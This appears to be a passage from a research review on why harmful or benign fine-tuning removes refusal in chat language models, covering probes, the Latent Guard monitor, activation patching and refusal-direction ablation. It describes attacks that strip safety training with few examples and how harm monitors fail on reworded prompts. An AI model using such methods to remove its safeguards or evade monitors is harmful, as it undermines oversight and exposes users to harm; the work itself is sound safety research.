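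To study refusal in Gemma 2 2B, the team picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model and combined them to approximate its refusal direction as closely as possible. They did the same with 64 features picked from the pretrained model's activations. Only five features were in both sets.

The approximation from the chat model's features had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, but ablating it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as ablating the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. The approximation from features picked from the pretrained model had a cosine of 0.34. Ablating it left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests. Features that existed before chat training had apparently come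 to respond to harmful instructions, and together they could control refusal.

Part of the contrast may come from where the team read the activations. They used the last token of the chat template in the chat model and a newline after the instruction in the pretrained model, which has no template. The result also doesn't rule out new features, because a dictionary trained on the pretrained model can only represent the chat model's activations using features learned from the pretrained model, and a cosine of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unaccounted for.

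Galichin and colleagues studied how chat training builds refusal, not how later fine-tuning removes it. If fine-tuning reverses this process, the features would still be in the model but respond less to harmful prompts. Applying the same dictionary to a chat model before and after harmful fine-tuning would test this directly.

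## Fine-tuned models still tell harmful prompts apart

Several teams have found that after harmful fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, a classifier that reads the model's activations can still, for the most part, separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is what we would expect if the fine-tuning left the model's features in place. But the prompts also differ in wording and topic, and pretrained models with no safety training separate them almost as well, which weakens the result as evidence about safety training.

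### Zhao and colleagues' test and Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the models' internal "belief" about harm. They define this belief geometrically, as in their clustering analysis. An instruction counts as internally harmful if its activation is closer to the centre of the activations for refused harmful instructions than to the centre for accepted harmless ones.

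In an online summary, Zhao and colleagues wrote that the fine-tuned models still viewed the harmful instructions "as harmless", which is backwards. Their project page describes a harmfulness signal that stayed largely unchanged. In one place, the page also extends this finding to the models' belief about refusal, but the paper's abstract does not. An unchanged refusal signal would be surprising, since that signal is supposed to follow what the model does.

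Latent Guard, their detector, classifies prompts by the same comparison. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, re-implemented it and give the score as

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{+}\big)-\cos\big(h_\ell,\mu_\ell^{-}\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at the last instruction token after layer $\ell$, with $\ell = 0$ for the embedding that enters the first layer. The vector $\mu_\ell^{+}$ is the average over 100 harmful prompts that the model refused, and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ is the average over 100 harmless prompts that it answered. Latent Guard flags a prompt if the score is zero or higher, and the developer can then cut off the model's response. The check adds very little computation, because the model already computes the activations.

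This recipe is hard to apply after harmful fine-tuning, because a model that complies with nearly everything leaves hardly any refused prompts for recomputing $\mu_\ell^{+}$. The developer can keep the original centres, but a shift in the activations may then move prompts across the fixed cut-off. Alternatively, the developer can choose the prompts by their labels, regardless of how the model responds.

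Zhao and colleagues found Latent Guard comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3 across several jailbreaks, and they describe it as robust to fine-tuning attacks. It did much worse when Mishra and colleagues tested it on 15 chat models with 2,248 reworded prompts. The rewording made harmful requests look legitimate, for example by adding a persuasive justification, and made harmless ones look alarming. Latent Guard's AUROC was at least 0.998 on ordinary prompts, but its median on the reworded ones was 0.62, compared with 0.75 for a word-count classifier. Giving Latent Guard 2,000 training examples per class, as many as the word-count classifier had, raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

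Mishra and colleagues also compared detectors with the model's own refusals at the same number of false alarms. Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, the refusals caught 32%, and Llama Guard 3 caught 40%. However, they tested intact chat models. After harmful fine-tuning, models refuse almost no harmful prompts, so even a mediocre detector could be useful if its signal remains after the training.

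### Frozen probes in six fine-tuned models

Lee and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on what survives fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train six chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B) on harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. Before this training, the models refused 91 to 100% of the harmful requests from AdvBench. After training on 100 examples, they refused at most 6%.

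The team fitted logistic-regression probes to each original model, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The probes took the model's activations at the last prompt token, 30, 45, 60 and 75% of the way through the layers. The team did not refit the probes after fine-tuning on the 100 examples, yet their AUROC was still at least 0.75 and usually higher than that of a word-count classifier. In Llama, which the team also fine-tuned on 5, 10 and 25 examples, the probes' AUROC never fell below 0.892.

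These figures are somewhat inflated because the team tested the frozen probes on the same prompts used to fit them. For Llama, the team also ran a stricter test on new prompts, excluding any that the fine-tuning could have used. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942 in this test, so even the lowest was slightly above the word-count classifier's 0.813.

Newly fitted probes scored even higher in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026). Tian, Li and colleagues trained two Llama models and a Qwen coding model on 300 harmful examples each, after which the models complied with 97 to 98% of harmful coding requests from HarmBench. Probes fitted separately before and after the training had almost the same AUROC at every layer, and it stayed above 0.97 in the late layers. Tian and colleagues point out that because they refitted the probes, this shows only that the information is still decodable,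 not that the original safety mechanism is intact.

An older experiment found a partial exception. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked the chat version of Llama 2 7B in two ways. One attack used 10 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, called identity shifting, used 10 examples that gave the model a new identity and taught it to begin its answers by introducing itself. Both attacks raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from close to 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale, as rated by GPT-4.

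Leong and colleagues computed the difference in means at each layer of the original model and used it as a frozen probe on the fine-tuned models. After training on harmful answers, the probe still worked well in the middle layers, but its performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19 of 32. After identity shifting, it worked about as well at every layer as it had in the original model. Both attacks made the model about equally harmful, so fine-tuning can remove refusal without making the probe less accurate, even in the late layers.

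The drop after layer 19 might mean that later layers no longer contain the information, or that they encode it differently. Tian and colleagues' late-layer results make the second explanation plausible, although those results come from other models.

Leong and colleagues also found that training on harmful answers moved the activations for harmful prompts further than those for harmless ones, while identity shifting moved both by about the same distance. They concluded that identity shifting moves activations perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Equal distances alone don't establish this, because both classes could have moved the same way along the direction. The frozen probe provides stronger evidence because it kept working, including by a measure that depends on a fixed threshold.

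### What a new threshold recovers

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the probes still mostly ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but their original threshold often no longer separated the two. On an evaluation set of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, accuracy at some depths in Tulu and the smaller OLMo was only 0.33 or 0.34. Calling every prompt harmless would score 0.33, so the probes were missing nearly all the harmful prompts.

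A provider can reset the threshold using only harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues did this with 100 such prompts, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the 200 harmful prompts and another 100 harmless ones, with ranges covering three training runs.

| Model | 30% depth | 45% depth | 60% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81–0.89 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.72–0.74 |
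| OLMo 2 7B | 0.96–0.97 | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.63–0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.76–0.83 |

A classifier that labels every prompt harmful would score 0.67 here, so the later layers' accuracy of 0.63 to 0.70 is worse than it looks. If about 5% of the new harmless prompts exceed the threshold, the probe detects roughly half of the harmful prompts in those layers. Under the same assumption, it detects nearly all of them at 30% depth in OLMo. The weaker results in later layers resemble what Leong and colleagues found in Llama 2, and suggest that a monitor meant to keep working after fine-tuning should use an earlier layer.

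In Llama, resetting the threshold also improved accuracy on the new prompts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, rose from 0.602 to 0.713. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 0.091 to 0.130, although the interval for the shallowest layer alone included zero. The new thresholds flagged 4 to 9% of harmless prompts, which, together with the balanced accuracy, implies that they caught only about half of the harmful ones.

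Resetting the threshold lowers accuracy when the old one still works. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on a Llama that they had fine-tuned on harmless data, balanced accuracy fell at all four depths, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. A provider would therefore want evidence of a shift before changing the threshold. Resetting it also doesn't restore refusal, because it changes only the monitor and leaves the model's behavior the same.

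### Pretrained models separate the same prompts

Lee and colleagues tested whether any of the surviving signal comes from safety training. They used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and both OLMo models, which had no chat or safety training. They gave each pretrained model exactly the same tokens as its chat version, including the chat template, and fitted new probes to both.

The probes on the pretrained models had an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. The chat model's probe scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but by only 0.026 to 0.043. Every result from the pretrained models was at least 0.061 above the word-count classifier's AUROC.

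AUROC is compressed near 1, so converting it to $d'$, assuming normally distributed scores, gives a fairer comparison. At layer 19 of Llama, the AUROC was 0.936 in the pretrained model and 0.971 in the chat model, which correspond to a $d'$ of about 2.15 and 2.68. About four-fifths of the chat model's separation is therefore present before safety training, which adds the rest.

An attacked chat model could lose everything that safety training added to this separation and still have an AUROC above 0.9, so the high scores after harmful fine-tuning are not evidence that any of the safety training survived. Lee and colleagues attribute the surviving separation to the pretrained representation. Zhou, Yu and colleagues had earlier used classifiers on hidden states to argue, in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, not alignment.

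This makes sense because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of texts such as crime reports, chemistry manuals and angry forum posts, and representing the kind of text helps it do so. Some of that information will distinguish requests for help with a crime from requests for a recipe, even if the model was never trained on which of them to answer.

Similar scores don't prove that the two models use the same features, because chat training could have replaced the pretrained features with new ones that separate the prompts equally well. Testing this requires fitting a probe to the pretrained model and applying it unchanged to the models fine-tuned from it.

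### Probes carried from base models to their successors

Tsatsos ran that test on four pretrained (base) models, using XSTest prompts, which he grouped by type. He tested each probe on a type left out of its training data, such as questions about historical events. On the developers' chat models, probes fitted to the base models had an AUROC of 0.872 to 0.938, compared with 0.899 to 0.951 for probes fitted to the chat models themselves. A probe fitted without data from a safety-trained model can therefore detect most of what a chat model's own probe can.

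The probes also remained accurate in the distilled models, despite rotation of up to 35 degrees. These models were trained on 800,000 samples selected with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos calls the accuracy similar rather than equivalent because the uncertainty intervals allow a loss of up to 0.045, and the loss could be larger because the test folds share training data.

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, which was a bigger problem than rotation. At the same threshold, they caught 59 to 81% of the benchmark's toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. So a low false alarm rate on ordinary instructions can hide a tendency to react to alarming topics.

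When Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models, they flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts as harmful. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, so distillation seems to have raised the scores without changing their order much. The scores shifted the other way in Lee and colleagues' attacked models, where the probes missed harmful prompts. How a threshold fails evidently depends on the training, so a correction that suits one kind of fine-tuning could make the errors worse for another.

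Tsatsos's results support the view that harm-related features from pretraining persist through later training. However, he did not measure whether any of the models refused, and neither kind of successor had gone through harmful fine-tuning. A more direct test of what survives an attack would be to fit a probe to a base model and apply it to a chat model that no longer refuses after harmful fine-tuning.

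### What it means to recognise harm

When researchers write that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, they mean at least that its activations differ between prompts that people have labelled harmful and harmless. That difference could be superficial. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts learn trigger words and the phrasing of instructions instead of harmfulness. Lee and colleagues' probes did better than word counts in most cases, so word counts alone can't explain the results in those cases, but the probes could still be detecting a prompt's meaning or topic instead of its harmfulness.

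Mishra and colleagues used a stricter comparison than word counts: a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarise what a text means. On the reworded prompts, with 2,000 training examples per class, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.794. A linear probe on the chat model's activations at the last instruction token scored 0.809. At the same false-alarm rate, the embedding classifier caught 33% of harmful prompts and the probe caught 32%. Because a summary of the text's meaning is enough to reach a similar score, the probe's result is weak evidence that the chat model's activations represent anything more, such as an objection to crime.

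In two cases, the activations contained information that the embedding classifier missed. When a persuasive justification surrounded the harmful request, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and it was higher in all 15 models. The probe was also much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that contained a few violent-sounding words. But at the threshold that gave this second result, it flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak as harmful.

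A harm score can also reflect the model's plan to refuse and not an assessment of the request. In an intact chat model, the two usually agree. Mishra and colleagues separated them by using prompts on which two models disagreed, so that one refused and the other answered. For models $A$ and $B$, they computed

$$\Pi = \text{AUROC}_A + \text{AUROC}_B - 1$$

where each AUROC measures how well a model's harm score predicts its own refusals on those prompts. If both scores depend only on the prompt, they rank the prompts in the same order. They must then predict one model's refusals as badly as they predict the other's well, and $\Pi$ is zero. If each score follows its own model's decision, $\Pi$ is positive. The model's own probability of starting with a refusal gave a value of 0.45.

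Latent Guard's score had a $\Pi$ of only 0.04 at the last instruction token, but 0.23 at the last token of the prompt. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens. However, $\Pi$ would not reflect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

Lee and colleagues' probes read the last prompt token, so in the original models they may have picked up both the harm in a request and the coming refusal. If a probe's score is the sum of these two parts, harmful fine-tuning that removes the refusal part would lower the scores of harmful prompts, and many would fall below the old threshold. The harm part would still place most of them above the harmless prompts. The AUROC would then be high and the old threshold useless, even if the harmless prompts' scores stayed the same. Reporting the average score of each class separately would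 show how much of the change this explains.

Even if a signal represents harm, it does not necessarily affect what the model writes. A probe is a classifier that the researcher attaches to the model. Its accuracy depends on what information the activations contain, while the model's answer depends on how its later layers use that information. For example, a probe could probably recover a prompt's length or language from the activations of a model that no longer refuses, but this would not show that the model bases its decisions on prompt length.

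*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) shows that the connection between a model's harm signal and its refusals can be loose before any harmful fine-tuning. In GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, harmful and harmless prompts were extremely well separated ($d'$ = 5.01), but the evidence that its refusals depend on the harm signal was only correlational. Interventions confirmed this dependence in only one of the four models compared, OLMo. In a third model, refusal followed broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

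Researchers would need to intervene on a fine-tuned model to show that it still uses its harmfulness signal, for example with Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task. If adding the harmfulness direction still changed the model's answer about baking a cake from "No" to "Certainly", the signal would still influence how the model assesses requests, even if it no longer led to refusal. If the answer stayed the same while a probe could still separate the prompts, the model would still encode the information but not use it in that assessment. Lee and colleagues used a different intervention, patching activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one to find where doing so could restore refusal.

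## Where the link from recognition to refusal breaks

A fine-tuned model that can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but answers both, has lost the link between recognising harm and refusing. In 2026, two teams tried to find where this link fails by copying activations between a model and its fine-tuned version. Lee and colleagues found that refusal returns about halfway through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, traced its loss to the last layer. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams copied activations and what they measured.

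### Patching between two models

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the matching activation from another run, then lets the network continue. Usually both runs use the same model, on two prompts that differ in one detail. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) instead patched between two models on the same prompt. They studied how Llama 7B tracks which object is in which box. Fine-tuning on arithmetic had raised accuracy on this task from 66% to 82%. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into parts of the original improved the original's answers. This could only work because the models still represented the information in compatible ways. Patching a chat model that has lost its refusals relies on the same compatibility.

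Refusal is harder to study than a one-word answer because it plays out over a whole response. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore repeated the patch for every generated token. At each step, they ran a safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the activations of chosen neurons into a model without that training, and added the patched model's next token to the text. Patching about 20,000 neurons, 3 to 6% of the total, recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, while patching the same number of random neurons had no effect. They looked for a small set because, as they point out, patching a large enough share of the neurons always restores safe behaviour, so success with a large set would be uninformative.

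Copying activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one tests whether they are sufficient to restore refusal, while copying in the other direction tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests can give different results. If refusal requires two signals and fine-tuning has damaged both, restoring one doesn't bring refusal back, but damaging either one in the original model stops it refusing. If one signal is enough, restoring either one brings refusal back, but damaging only one in the original model doesn't stop it refusing. They also warn that an activation copied at a late layer already reflects undamaged versions of everything before it.

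### The transition depth

Lee and colleagues ran each of their six harmfully fine-tuned models and its original version on the same tokens, and replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream after one layer with the original's. They did this for every prompt token and every generated token, a procedure they call lockstep patching. They counted a response as a refusal if it was coherent and contained an explicit refusal phrase.

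The patch overwrites the vector for every token, so nothing the fine-tuned model computed below the patch can reach the output. The patched model is equivalent to a hybrid with the original model's layers up to the patch and the fine-tuned model's layers above it. The experiment therefore measures how many of the lower layers must come from the original model for the hybrid to refuse.

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31, the effect of patching rises abruptly between layers 12 and 15. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on only 0 to 5% of harmful requests. Patching at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91%, and patching at layer 18 on 90 to 93%, close to the original model's rate. The team defines the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer where patching produces at least half the refusal rate that patching at the last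 layer does.

The table gives their average depths as layer numbers. The fourth column is for the smallest number of harmful examples that removed refusal in at least one run.

| Model | Layers | Fewest examples that removed refusal | Transition depth with that number | Transition depth with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 32 | 25 | 13 | 15 |
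| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 5 | 15 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 10 | 18 | 31 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 48 | 5 | 33 | 39 |

The mean of layer 17 for Llama comes from a different set of training runs than the layer-15 result. The team tested only every third layer in those runs, and the reported mean and spread match two runs at layer 15 and one at layer 21. The transition is sharp within each run, but its location varies between runs and is known only to within a few layers.

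Training on more harmful examples moved the transition deeper in all six models, though not steadily. In Llama, the average depth was 12, 14, 18, 17 and 17 with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. None of the six averages changed between 50 and 100 examples. The agreement across models is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because two of the models descend from Llama and two from OLMo. With four independent families, all four would move deeper by chance one time in 16.

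These results show that refusal can disappear without damage to how the lower layers recognise harm. When Lee and colleagues patched Llama at layer 12, the layers above received the original model's full representation of the harmful request, but Llama still complied. The changes in layers 13 to 31 were therefore enough to remove refusal. Patching at layer 15 restored refusal, so the changes in layers 16 to 31 were mostly not enough on their own.

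The method can't show that the lower layers are undamaged, or that the changes in layers 13 to 15 would remove refusal on their own. Lee and colleagues say that patching one layer bounds the damage only from above. Testing the opposite hybrid, with fine-tuned lower layers and original upper ones, would help fill this gap. Lee and colleagues patched from a fine-tuned model into the original only for models they had attacked with the lower layers frozen, where the transition had moved to higher layers.

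### Controls for the patch

Enough unfamiliar activations might make a model give a generic refusal, whatever the activations represent. To test this in Llama, Lee and colleagues patched in the original model's state from either a different harmful prompt or a harmless one. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the patched model refused, with ranges over three training runs.

| Source of the original state | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
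|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 0% | 0% | 15–75% | 90–95% | 95–97% | 93–95% |
| Another harmful prompt | 0% | 0% | 15–47% | 47–55% | 47–57% | 90–95% |
| A harmless prompt | 0% | 0–3% | 5–10% | 0–7% | 0–3% | 0% |

The harmless source never produced more than 10% refusals, which rules out the generic explanation. By layer 27, another harmful prompt produced refusals about as often as the right one, so the state there seems to carry a refusal that depends little on the user's request.

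The lower rates at layers 18 and 23, about one half, are weak evidence that the refusal signal in the middle layers is specific to the request. Lee and colleagues conclude that recovery depends partly on a match between the source and the request. But if the borrowed state had replaced all the input to the upper layers, those layers would have processed the other harmful request, and the model would have refused it about as often as in the matched test. The mismatched replacement must have been imperfect in some way, perhaps because the prompts differed in length.

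The team also tested whether a single direction could account for what the patch restores. At a given layer, they collected the differences between the original and fine-tuned states across prompts and found the direction that captured most of them. They then added back only the part of the difference along that direction. In OLMo 2 13B, this worked nearly as well as the full patch at layer 17 (82% refusals compared with 93%) and equally well at layer 22 (100% for both).

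In a Llama model with the usual attention-only LoRA, adding back only the direction of greatest difference restored no refusals at layers 22 and 26, while the full patch restored 93% and 95%. Adding back everything except that direction restored only 10% and 7%, so restoring most refusals apparently required both parts together. The direction of greatest difference may not be the refusal direction, but the result makes it less likely that tracking any one direction would capture what fine-tuning removed from Llama.

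### The output-routing account

Guo and colleagues studied how models lose refusal through benign fine-tuning. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o, which reduced its attack success rate on the HEx-PHI benchmark to 0%. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%. They propose that the model still represents harm internally, but that layers near the output no longer turn this information into a refusal.

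The usual alternative explanation is gradient conflict, in which a few benign examples happen to push the weights against safety. Fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen for low conflict still raised the attack success rate to between 53 and 71%, depending on the selection method and the starting model. Conflict affected how much refusal weakened in some of these comparisons, but refusal could weaken without strong conflict.

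One part of their case concerns how sensitive refusal is to small weight changes. For one weight matrix $b$, they compute an empirical Fisher matrix

$$\hat{F}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_{\theta_b}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\theta_b$ contains the matrix's weights and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model answers harmful prompt $x_i$ with refusal $y_i$. The largest eigenvalue, which they use as a measure of curvature or sharpness, is high if a small change to the weights in the worst direction would strongly affect the probability of refusing.

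The added refusal training lowered this sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Benign fine-tuning lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix through which the layer's feed-forward block (MLP) writes to the residual stream. For comparison, the team trained another model on science questions and measured the sharpness of its correct answers, which the same benign fine-tuning raised only 1.2-fold in the last layer. The team concludes that refusal depends on a narrow path near the output that fine-tuning makes fragile.

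A fall in the probability of refusing could produce much of this pattern by itself. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) is $1-p$, and the Fisher matrix depends on squared gradients. Lowering $p$ from 0.99 to 0.967 makes $1-p$ 3.3 times as large and its square about 11 times as large. The test prompts also came from the refusal-training set, so the model had probably learned to give those refusals with near certainty, which would make the initial sharpness very low.

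This doesn't explain why the middle layers became less sharp, so the location of the increase may still be informative. But sharpness measures how sensitive refusal is to further weight changes, so it doesn't identify which weight changes removed refusal. The team also measured the increase after refusal had weakened, so the result can't show that a sharp last layer made refusal easy to break. Measuring sharpness at checkpoints during the 100-example run would show whether the increase came before refusal weakened.

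The second part of the case uses the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix, giving a logit $z_{\ell,t}$ for every possible next token $t$. Guo and colleagues did this at the position from which the model predicts the first token of its response. They compared a set of refusal tokens $R$ with a set of compliance tokens $C$:

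$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in C} z_{\ell,t}$$

Before benign fine-tuning, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers, so the margin $m_\ell$ became positive. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. The team concludes that the refusal signal is still present but the compliance signal exceeds it, which would help explain why a few safety examples can restore refusal.

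That reading is plausible, but the analysis covers only harmful prompts. The scores of common opening words might rise towards the output on any prompt. Running the logit lens on harmless prompts would show how much of the surviving rise is a response to harm.

The strongest claim rests on patching. Guo and colleagues copied the residual stream from the refusing model into the benignly fine-tuned one, at a single layer and only at the position that predicts the first token. They measured the effect as

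$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{tuned}}}{m^{\text{original}} - m^{\text{tuned}}}$$

where $m^{(\ell)}$ is the final margin after patching layer $\ell$, averaged over prompts, and the other two terms are the average margins of the unpatched models. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. Patching the last layer in the opposite direction turned the refusing model's margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change in behaviour.

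### Why patching the last layer nearly always works

After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, and the first token depends only on the vector at that one position. Replacing that vector with the original model's therefore makes the fine-tuned model's first-token output almost the same as the original's. If fine-tuning had left these two final steps unchanged, the effect would be exactly 100%, wherever the damage had occurred. The 96.9% figure thus mostly measures how little they changed.

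Suppose fine-tuning had altered only layer 5. The change would still carry through to the last layer's output, so replacing that output would fully restore the refusal margin, and the opposite patch would fully remove it. Testing both directions is useful in the middle of a network, but at the end both tests succeed almost by construction. Nanda makes the same point about a simpler task in *Attribution Patching*, calling the result after the final layer obvious because the model's answer is read from that point.

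Lee and colleagues use the last-layer patch only to measure the most refusal a patch could restore. They also found that removing the refusal direction at the last layer alone stopped the original models from refusing. Since changing the last layer can control refusal even before fine-tuning, this control can't show where fine-tuning did its damage.

The more informative part of Guo and colleagues' curve is how much the effect grows from one layer to the next, particularly just before the end. A large jump at the last layer would be some evidence of a late change, though patching a single position could also produce such a jump when the damage is early. After a patch at layer 15, for example, the later layers still use the other tokens' vectors, which come from the fine-tuned model. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness is clearest at the last token of the instruction, before the template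 tokens. If fine-tuning had weakened a signal there, patching only the last position might restore little until the patch came so late that the other tokens no longer mattered.

### One pattern of damage, two results

Even with patches at every token, the same damage could produce both a transition in the middle of the network and a maximum at the end. Consider a model with 32 layers whose refusal margin is +4 before fine-tuning. Let fine-tuning reduce each layer's contribution by 0.25, so that the total damage is 8 and the margin falls to −4. If the contributions simply add up, patching after the first $\ell$ layers leaves the damage only in the layers above, and the margin is

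$$m^{(\ell)} = 4 - 0.25\,(32-\ell)$$

The effect, as Guo and colleagues define it, is then $\ell/32$.

| Original layers below the patch | Margin | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.00 | 25% | Complies |
| 15 | −0.25 | 47% | Complies |
| 17 | +0.25 | 53% | Refuses |
| 31 | +3.75 | 97% | Refuses |
| 32 | +4.00 | 100% | Refuses |

Refusal returns abruptly at the seventeenth layer, while the effect climbs steadily and peaks at the last layer. The damage is the same at every layer, so neither of these two is special. Lee and colleagues would see the abrupt change because they counted refusals, while Guo and colleagues would see the steady climb because they measured a continuous margin.

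In this model, the transition depth is where the damage remaining above the patch becomes smaller than the original margin. This could explain why more harmful examples moved the transition deeper. For instance, doubling the damage to 0.5 per layer would move the transition from 16 layers to 24. This account less easily explains why the transition stopped moving between 50 and 100 examples. In the four models where Lee and colleagues checked, the weight changes became more concentrated in deeper layers over that range, but the average transition depth stayed the same. Real layers also interact, so their effects don't simply add up.

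### Differences in data and training

The teams also fine-tuned their models in different ways, so the damage itself may have been different.

| | Lee and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Six released chat models | Llama 3.1 8B with extra refusal training |
| Training data | 5 to 100 harmful examples | 100 benign examples |
| Weights trained | Rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices | All weights |
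| Positions patched | Every prompt token and every generated token | The position that predicts the first token |
| Outcome measured | Share of full responses that refuse | Margin between refusal and compliance tokens |

LoRA on the attention matrices leaves every feed-forward weight unchanged, including the last layer's down-projection, which Guo and colleagues emphasise. Lee and colleagues' models lost refusal after this kind of fine-tuning, so refusal can disappear without a change to that matrix. In Llama, the fine-tuned layers above the transition could still produce a refusal when they received the original state from the layers below. Damage to the last layer alone therefore does not explain the loss of refusal in those runs.

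It might still fit benign full fine-tuning. Alpaca examples teach the model to start answering at once, and training that can change every weight might make much of this change in the layers near the output. The extra refusal training might also have made refusal depend more on late layers, if GPT-4o's refusals tended to open with the same few words.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the training method matters. Fine-tuning their refusal-trained Llama on the same number of Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate to 11.0% with LoRA and 59.6% with full fine-tuning. But the LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size. Separating the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the patching method would require applying lockstep patching to the benignly fine-tuned model and single-position patching to the harmfully fine-tuned ones.

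The other evidence from a benignly fine-tuned model points to changes well before the last layer. In the medical Llama that Chhabra and colleagues studied, the refusal signal at layer 13 was weaker mainly because the inputs to that layer had changed, and they describe their repair as restoring what earlier layers no longer provide. This fits either a transition in the middle of the network or damage spread over many layers, and it doesn't rule out further changes above layer 13. However, that model still refused plain harmful requests, so it hadn't suffered the kind of collapse that Guo and colleagues observed.

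### Swapping weights instead of activations

An activation can be important because its own layer changed during training or because it collects the effects of changes in earlier layers. To separate these possibilities, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copy the weights of one attention head or feed-forward neuron from an instruction-tuned model into its pretrained version and run the result on the same input. They then measure how far this moves an internal state associated with following instructions towards its value in the instruction-tuned model.

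The components whose weights carried the change tended to be in shallow layers. Attention heads in the middle layers gathered and passed on the signal, and later components turned it into text. The study shows that a behaviour can become visible far from where training introduced it, but it covers instruction following, and refusal may be organised differently.

Lockstep patching is closer to a weight swap than single-position patching is, because it gives the same result as replacing a whole block of lower layers with the originals. The corresponding test of the output-routing account would restore only the original last-layer down-projection in Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned model. If refusal returned, that would be direct evidence that the change to this matrix helped remove it. If refusal didn't return, the account could be right only if the routing also depended on other weights that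 fine-tuning had changed.

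## Whether drift causes the loss of refusal

Ablating the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, so damage to that direction can cause the loss of refusal. It is less clear whether drift from fine-tuning is what makes fine-tuned models comply. Du and colleagues argue that drift is one of the causes, while Asif and Mohammadi Amiri say only that the changes they measured are "consistent with" the loss of safety. Correlations across checkpoints can't show whether drift is a cause or a side effect, because training changes many things in the model at once.

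### What would show that drift is the cause

The ideal experiment would change the drift and nothing else. Two copies of a chat model would be fine-tuned on the same data and end up with weight updates of the same size, but the refusal signal would drift in only one. If only that copy stopped refusing, drift would be the cause.

The idea that drift causes the loss of refusal has two main alternatives. Training could move the refusal signal and separately make the model compliant, so that drift is only a by-product. Or drift could be one of several causes, with some kinds of training removing refusal through drift and others by different means.

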